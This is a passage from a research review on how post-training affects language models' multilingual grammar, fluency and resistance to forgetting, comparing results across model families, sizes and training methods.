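| Language score, task arithmetic | 55.7 | 57.3 | 58.1 | 63.6 |
| Instruction score, official assistant | 54.1 | 76.0 | 74.6 | 80.7 |
| Instruction score, weighted average | 43.4 | 63.1 | 59.5 | 66.8 |
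| Instruction score, task arithmetic | 55.9 | 76.2 | 77.7 | 81.0 |

The most striking result is in Basque, where the official assistant scored 7 points below its base model. Task arithmetic produced a model of the same size that beat the base model in Basque and followed instructions slightly better than the official assistant. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore has enough capacity for both stronger Basque than the base model's and the official assistant's ability to follow instructions.

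But the merge added knowledge from 3.5 billion tokens of new Basque text, which may have hidden a remaining loss from post-training. It could also have taken capacity from abilities that these tests don't measure, and IFEval doesn't measure whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

In the other three languages, neither method preserved both instruction following and language ability. Task arithmetic kept the instruction scores but left the language scores well below the base model's. The weighted average came within 0.2 points of the base model in Catalan but lost 15 points in instruction following. Task arithmetic also did not work equally well on other models. When Valero and colleagues used it to add Galician to Llama 3.1, the instruction score fell from 58.7 to 35.0. These partial results are consistent with displacement, but they are weak evidence for it because changing the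 merging method altered the outcome by 10 points or more at the same model size.

Training on a new language also lowered scores in some other languages. To protect English, the researchers included about 0.3 billion tokens of it in each training set. After Basque training, the Llama base model's English score rose from 72.8 to 74.9, while its Galician, Catalan and Spanish scores each fell by 2 to 3 points. Mixing may protect mainly the languages in the mixture. However, the researchers did not run a comparison without English, and English scores fell slightly after Galician and Catalan training.

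### Keeping Norwegian fluent

In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent the damage. They started with an 11-billion-parameter base model that had been trained extensively on Norwegian text. To teach it how to answer users, they fine-tuned it on 1,000 English conversations in a single pass. They then used reinforcement learning with Norwegian prompts. The model wrote eight replies to each prompt, and another language model, Mistral Nemo, graded their overall quality. Apart from the replies in the 1,000 English conversations, all the replies the model trained on were its own.

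For comparison, the researchers took the same model after the English stage and fine-tuned it on replies machine-translated into Norwegian. Both versions used the same prompts and number of training examples. Five native speakers compared how fluently the two versions wrote, and preferred the reinforcement learning version in 67.5% of comparisons, counting a tie as half. About a third of the comparisons were ties. In the rest, most of the difference came from occasional phrases that sounded like translated English.

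Native speakers preferred the model's writing to that of its judge, Mistral Nemo, in 91.8% of comparisons, so the model did not get its fluency from the judge. Samuel and colleagues repeated the training with eight different judges and scored fluency automatically. The judges themselves scored between 39.0 and 84.2, but the models trained with them all scored between 92.1 and 94.2. A judge apparently has to understand Norwegian well enough to recognise a good answer, but does not have to write Norwegian well.

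Reinforcement learning did not fully reverse the loss of fluency caused by even a short supervised stage. The final model scored 94.2 for fluency after one pass through the English conversations, compared with 92.8 after four. When the researchers translated the conversations into Norwegian first, a single pass lowered the final score to 91.0.

The experiment is only a partial test for displacement. The native speakers judged only fluency, so the two versions may not have been equally helpful or safe. Neither finished assistant was compared with the base model, so both may have lost some fluency.

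Lack of capacity still probably doesn't explain the difference, since even a million short replies would take up less than 2% of the capacity of a model this size. The quality of the Norwegian mattered much more. Samuel and colleagues translated the same replies with five systems and trained a model on each translation. The models' fluency scores ranged from 68.2 to 85.7, although they all learned from the same number of examples.

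## How does model size change the trade-off?

Researchers at Anthropic produced the first evidence that the alignment tax shrinks with model size, though they tested only in English. Askell and colleagues used a series of models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each trained on 400 billion tokens. Adding a prompt of sample conversations lowered programming scores only in the smaller models, but it made models of all sizes slightly worse at predicting the last word of a passage. The loss was also small when they trained the models to behave as if the prompt were there.

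*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) compared models before and after RLHF, using their average scores on seven tests, including general knowledge, common sense and school science. RLHF lowered the scores of small models, a loss the paper calls a "severe" alignment tax. At 13 and 52 billion parameters, the RLHF models scored higher than their base models when the prompt contained no examples, and about the same when it included a few sample answers. The large models' gain may therefore have come mostly from handling questions without examples better, since sample answers give a base model much the same help.

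Bai and colleagues at Anthropic warned that studying only small models could mislead researchers about larger ones. But OpenAI's InstructGPT, which was larger than any of their models, still lost ability in reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. The two studies are hard to compare because OpenAI included a supervised stage that Anthropic skipped, and Anthropic didn't test translation. These results therefore don't show whether a larger model loses less ability in a language such as Hebrew.

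### One family at four sizes

Chen and Jumelet provide the best evidence on that point, because they tested Gemma 3 at 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters in all 101 languages. The table gives the normalized tax, the share of above-chance accuracy lost after post-training, for the smallest and largest models.

| Text in Common Crawl (tokens) | Tax at 1 billion parameters | Tax at 27 billion parameters | Reduction |
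|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 billion | 23.4% | 7.1% | 70% |
| 1 to 100 billion | 33.6% | 9.3% | 72% |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 36.9% | 16.1% | 56% |
| Up to 10 million | 35.9% | 20.6% | 43% |

The larger model lost less in every tier, but the improvement was smaller in languages with little text. The bottom tier lost 1.5 times as much as the top tier at 1 billion parameters and 2.9 times as much at 27 billion. A larger model can thus reduce the loss for everyone and still leave speakers of low-resource languages further behind in relative terms. The gap between the two tiers hardly changed in percentage points, from 12.5 to 13.5.

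The bottom tier's tax fell from 33.0% at 4 billion parameters to 12.0% at 12 billion, then rose to 20.6% at 27 billion. The rise could easily be noise, because only 11 of the 24 languages got worse and the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 5.4 points to a rise of 27.3. The 12-billion figure is especially unreliable, with an interval that includes zero. If the true tax at 27 billion were also 12%, it would be 1.7 times the top tier's, hardly more than the ratio at 1 billion. The next tier up gives some independent support for a widening ratio, since its tax went from 1.6 to 2.3 times the top tier's.

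These averages hide differences between languages. Slovak and Russian each have about 4,000 sentence pairs, so their scores are fairly precise. Post-training lowered the smallest model's Slovak score from 83.6% to 66.5%, a loss of about half its above-chance accuracy, and the largest model's from 96.0% to 89.9%. In Russian, the loss shrank from 8.4 points in the smallest model to 3.2 in the largest. In Skolt Sami, a language of northern Finland in the bottom tier, the loss instead grew from 1.5 points to 7.9. Skolt Sami has only 263 pairs, so its scores are less precise, and the larger loss amounts to about 21 pairs.

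### Do other families show the same pattern?

Gemma 3 is only one family, so the next table gives the average loss over all languages for the five families that Chen and Jumelet tested at several sizes. The figures come from their test with a cue in the tested language, because some Qwen base models scored oddly low without one.

| Family | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Points lost, in the same order |
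|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1, 4, 12, 27 | 9.0, 7.6, 5.0, 4.6 |
| Gemma 4 | 2, 4, 26, 31 | 8.9, 7.8, 10.5, 10.3 |
| Llama 3 | 1, 3, 8 | 4.7, 4.0, 1.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14, 30 | 2.8, 3.0, 3.3, 2.1, 2.6, 2.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.8, 2, 4, 9, 35 | 1.8, 1.7, 1.5, 1.3, 0.6 |

The loss shrank with size in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5, changed little in Qwen 3 and grew in Gemma 4. However, most of Llama's improvement comes between 3 and 8 billion parameters, where the series also switches from Llama 3.2 to Llama 3.1. The largest Qwen models and the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 are mixtures of experts, which use only 3 to 4 billion of their parameters for each word piece, so they do roughly as much computation per word as a 4-billion-parameter model despite having far more storage. This design does not explain Gemma 4's results, since the 31-billion-parameter version uses all its parameters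 and lost almost as much.

Size looks even less important in comparisons between model families. TinyAya's normalized tax was only 1.4%, while the largest Gemma 4 model, with about nine times as many parameters, had a normalized tax of 30.9%, a difference that size alone cannot explain.

TinyAya's 1.4% tax probably understates its loss. When the tax is calculated from the average accuracies in each tier, it is between 2% and 12%, so the overall figure is lower than any tier's. This can happen because Chen and Jumelet average the taxes of individual languages, and a small gain in a language near chance counts as a large negative tax. For example, a rise from 52% to 55% gives a tax of −150%. Without a cue, TinyAya's accuracy fell by 2.1 points, twice as much as the largest Qwen 3.5 model's. Gemma 4's fell by 9.5 points, and its loss is by far the largest on either measure.

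Size may still matter. Suppose one developer's recipe lowers a small model's multilingual score by 2 points and a large one's by 1, while another developer's recipe lowers them by 12 and 10. The large model loses less under both recipes, but comparing the first developer's small model with the second's large one would suggest that larger models lose more. Comparing models from the same family is fairer because their recipes and pretraining data are likely to be more alike.

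Model family seems to matter more than size. Among models with roughly 3 to 5 billion parameters, the loss with a cue ranges from 1.4 points in TinyAya to 7.8 in Gemma 4. Within Gemma 3, going from 1 to 27 billion parameters changed the loss by only 4.4 points. The languages that lose most also differ between families. Chen and Jumelet ranked the languages by tax in each family, and the average correlation between two families' rankings was only 0.21.

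*CapTrack* (2026), a broader study of forgetting after instruction tuning and DPO, found no consistent relationship between model size and forgetting for most abilities, although small models forgot more of some. It pooled small, medium and large models from different families, so differences in how they were trained may have hidden an effect of size.

### More predictable stories

Size also seems to limit how much post-training changes a model's fiction. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, gave models the opening of a short story from *The New Yorker* and had them write the next sentence. Sui then calculated how surprising the author's sentence and the model's own sentence were to that same model:

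surprise ratio = surprise of the author's sentence ÷ surprise of the model's sentence

Surprise here is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each word piece. A higher ratio means the model's writing is more predictable than the author's.

| Model | Ratio, base | Ratio, instruction-tuned | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 2.18 | 3.01 | 38% |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion | 2.19 | 2.48 | 13% |
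| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 2.15 | 2.32 | 8% |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 2.20 | 3.30 | 50% |
| OLMo 3, 32 billion | 2.15 | 2.99 | 39% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 2.21 | 3.90 | 76% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 2.15 | 3.29 | 53% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 2.33 | 3.60 | 55% |

The base models were about equally predictable at every size, so nearly all the difference arose in post-training. In both OLMo families, the effect was smaller in larger models. Sui describes a steady decline in Gemma 3 too, but the published ratios show no improvement beyond 12 billion parameters. Model family again mattered at least as much as size. Instruction tuning did not make the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1's stories any more predictable.

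These results are only loosely comparable to a loss of grammar. Developers may want an assistant to write predictable prose, and a model could keep the ability to write surprising sentences without using it. Sui found that more surprising sentences tended to get higher quality scores from an automatic judge, but the correlations were only around 0.1. All the stories were in English.

### Holding safety constant

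Because a less aligned model can appear to lose less ability, Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposes measuring the loss at a fixed safety target. Researchers would train models of every size until they reach the target and only then measure how much ability each has lost. For one language, with an arbitrary target of 2%, this would give

capability cost = base accuracy − accuracy once the rate of harmful answers reaches 2%

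The target would also need a limit on needless refusals, because a model that refuses everything gives no harmful answers.

Chen and Jumelet did not measure how safe or helpful the released Gemma 3 models were, so we can't tell whether the models are equally aligned. If the largest model is also the best aligned, its advantage at equal alignment would be greater than the tax figures suggest. If Google trained the smallest model harder to make up for its weaknesses, the largest model's advantage would be smaller. The RefusEU experiment hints that size helps. Training on all 12 languages left the 70-billion-parameter Llama safer than the 8-billion one and lowered its exam score by a smaller percentage.

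Canale also suggests expressing a loss as the amount of training compute needed to make up for it. The Gemma 3 scores allow a rough version that uses model size instead. After post-training, the 27-billion-parameter model got 79.5% of the sentence pairs right, while the 4-billion-parameter base model got 81.4%. The larger model also scored lower when both had a cue in the tested language. By this measure, post-training more than cancelled out the gain from going from 4 to 27 billion parameters, even though the loss was under 5 points. Scores on this test rise slowly with size, so making up even a small loss takes a much larger model. As in every comparison from this study, the chat format may account for part of the loss.

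Canale's own experiments measured how much training a safety target requires, not how much ability it costs. The effort follows the formula

effort = a × N^α

where N is the size of the model and a and α are constants for a particular risk and training method. If α is below 1, effort grows more slowly than size. To make text classifiers resist attacks, the compute needed grew as N^0.60, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. For Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, α was 0.48 for correcting risky stated preferences and −0.05 for correcting false answers. Larger models therefore needed less safety training relative to their size. This might also mean less damage to other languages, but the experiments did not test that.

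Small models can understate how fast the effort of correcting risks grows with model size. Suppose that, in a model of size N, correcting one risk takes 10 × N^0.5 units of effort and correcting another takes N^1.2. At N = 1, the first accounts for most of the total, which grows roughly as N^0.56. At N = 100, the second accounts for most of it, and the total grows roughly as N^1.0. Canale proves that the exponent rises in this way whenever the total is a sum of such terms, because the fastest-growing term takes up a larger share as N rises. Bai and colleagues' small models instead made alignment look more harmful to performance than it was in large ones.

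### What else changes with size?

A larger model has more capacity, but it also starts out as a better language model, may share more between languages, and may forget less when training continues. Any of these differences could reduce the loss of multilingual ability.

Lack of room could be part of the problem in the smallest Gemma 3 model. By the earlier storage estimate, a million short replies could fill up to 15% of a 1-billion-parameter model, but only 0.6% of a 27-billion one. If those replies displaced a fixed amount of older material, the share of the model's abilities lost should halve with every doubling of size. The actual loss fell much more slowly. Without a cue, Gemma 3 lost 9.4, 7.0, 5.6 and 4.7 points at the four sizes, which fits

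points lost = 9.4 × N^−0.21

with N in billions of parameters. Each doubling removed only about 13% of the loss. Four averages are too few to establish a law, and Google may have used different post-training data at each size. But spare room grows far too quickly with size to explain why so much of the loss remained at 27 billion parameters.

A better base model could lose less even if post-training disturbed it just as much. Post-training mostly reversed weak preferences for the grammatical sentence, and a model that has learned a language more thoroughly should have fewer of these. This would also help explain why low-resource languages benefited less from size, since weak preferences were still common in those languages at 27 billion parameters. Researchers could test this by comparing sentence pairs for which a small and a large base model preferred the grammatical sentence by equal margins.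 If post-training reversed the same number of these preferences in each model, the base model's knowledge would explain the whole effect of size.

The evidence on cross-lingual transfer is mixed. The ATLAS experiments found less interference between languages in larger models, so English alignment data might do less harm in those models. But when Dobler and colleagues trained Qwen 3 base models on puzzles, almost all of the gains carried over to maths in other languages at every size.

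### Does a larger model forget less?

Bai and colleagues expected resistance to forgetting to help explain their results, and Shenfeld and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which larger models forgot less. Larger models also forgot less in translation tuning when compared with smaller models from the same family. However, in most such experiments, the larger model also receives less new training per parameter.

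*A Deafening Silence* (2026) shows why the effect of model size is hard to isolate. It trained Pythia models, an open series made for research, on 40 million tokens of Korean text. Forgetting, measured as the rise in prediction loss, fell from 3.1 nats in the 160-million-parameter model to 0.10 in the 12-billion-parameter one. A rise of 3.1 nats means that the model gives the correct next token, on average, about 1/22 of the probability it gave before, while a rise of 0.10 lowers that probability by only about 10%. But the large model also had much less Korean text relative to its size, with one token for every 300 parameters compared with one for every 4 in the small model.

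When Korean training data increased from 40 million to 160 million tokens, forgetting rose from 0.238 to 0.305 nats in a 6.9-billion-parameter model and from 0.044 to 0.076 nats in a 12-billion-parameter model. Large models can evidently keep forgetting as training continues. The larger model still forgot less after 160 million tokens than the smaller one did after 40 million, although it had seen more than twice as many tokens per parameter. Its size may explain this, but so may its learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters and was a third of the smaller model's.

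Much of this forgetting was avoidable without a larger model. *A Deafening Silence* trained a 410-million-parameter model on computer code and found that changing how training updated the output layer removed 56% of the forgetting. The model also learned the code better than it did without the change.

### Pretraining tokens per parameter

More pretraining can also make a small model more fragile. If a developer trains models with 1 and 27 billion parameters on the same text, the smaller one gets 27 times as many tokens per parameter. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* found that high ratios can hurt performance after fine-tuning. After instruction tuning, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard tests than a version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about as well as one pretrained on 1.5 trillion. A 7-billion-parameter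 OLMo model showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for the smaller model. The larger model's advantage may come from its lower ratio and could disappear with more pretraining.

The ratio of training tokens to parameters does not predict the loss of grammar on its own. Qwen 3's pretraining text came to about 36 trillion tokens. If every size trained on all of it, the smallest model had 60,000 tokens per parameter and the 14-billion-parameter model had about 2,600. With a cue, the two models lost almost the same amount, 2.8 and 2.6 points respectively.

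One possible reason for the fragility is limited capacity, since a model that has stored more text in the same parameters may have to lose more of it to learn anything new. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) points instead to the learning rate, which developers usually lower towards the end of pretraining. The paper found that lowering it makes a model "sharper", meaning that small random changes to its parameters alter its predictions more.

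Rofin and colleagues' best evidence comes from SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining. When Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned copies saved at different points, forgetting jumped in those saved after the learning rate began to fall, which is also when sharpness jumped. If the model had been gradually running out of capacity, forgetting should have increased throughout pretraining rather than suddenly when the developers began lowering the learning rate.

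They also fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models, including Gemma 3, on Anthropic's conversation data at several learning rates. When the models had learned the conversations equally well, those trained at lower rates kept more of their general abilities. The researchers measured learning on the training data, so the models may not have been equally good assistants. Still, the same model could fit the same conversations with more or less forgetting, which would not be possible if a fixed lack of capacity caused the forgetting.

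The learning rate probably does not fully explain the effect of longer pretraining. In a controlled experiment, *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on different amounts of text and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. Even so, the models pretrained on more text were more fragile.

Even then, much of the damage may be preventable without making the model larger. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) pretrained a 60-million-parameter model on 192 billion tokens, or 3,200 per parameter, using a method that favours parameter values that can shift slightly without changing the model's predictions much. After fine-tuning on computer code, the model forgot 80% less than an ordinarily pretrained model that had learned the code equally well. The advantage grew with the amount of pretraining,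 which should leave a model with less spare capacity. The largest of these models had 150 million parameters, far fewer than the smallest Gemma 3.
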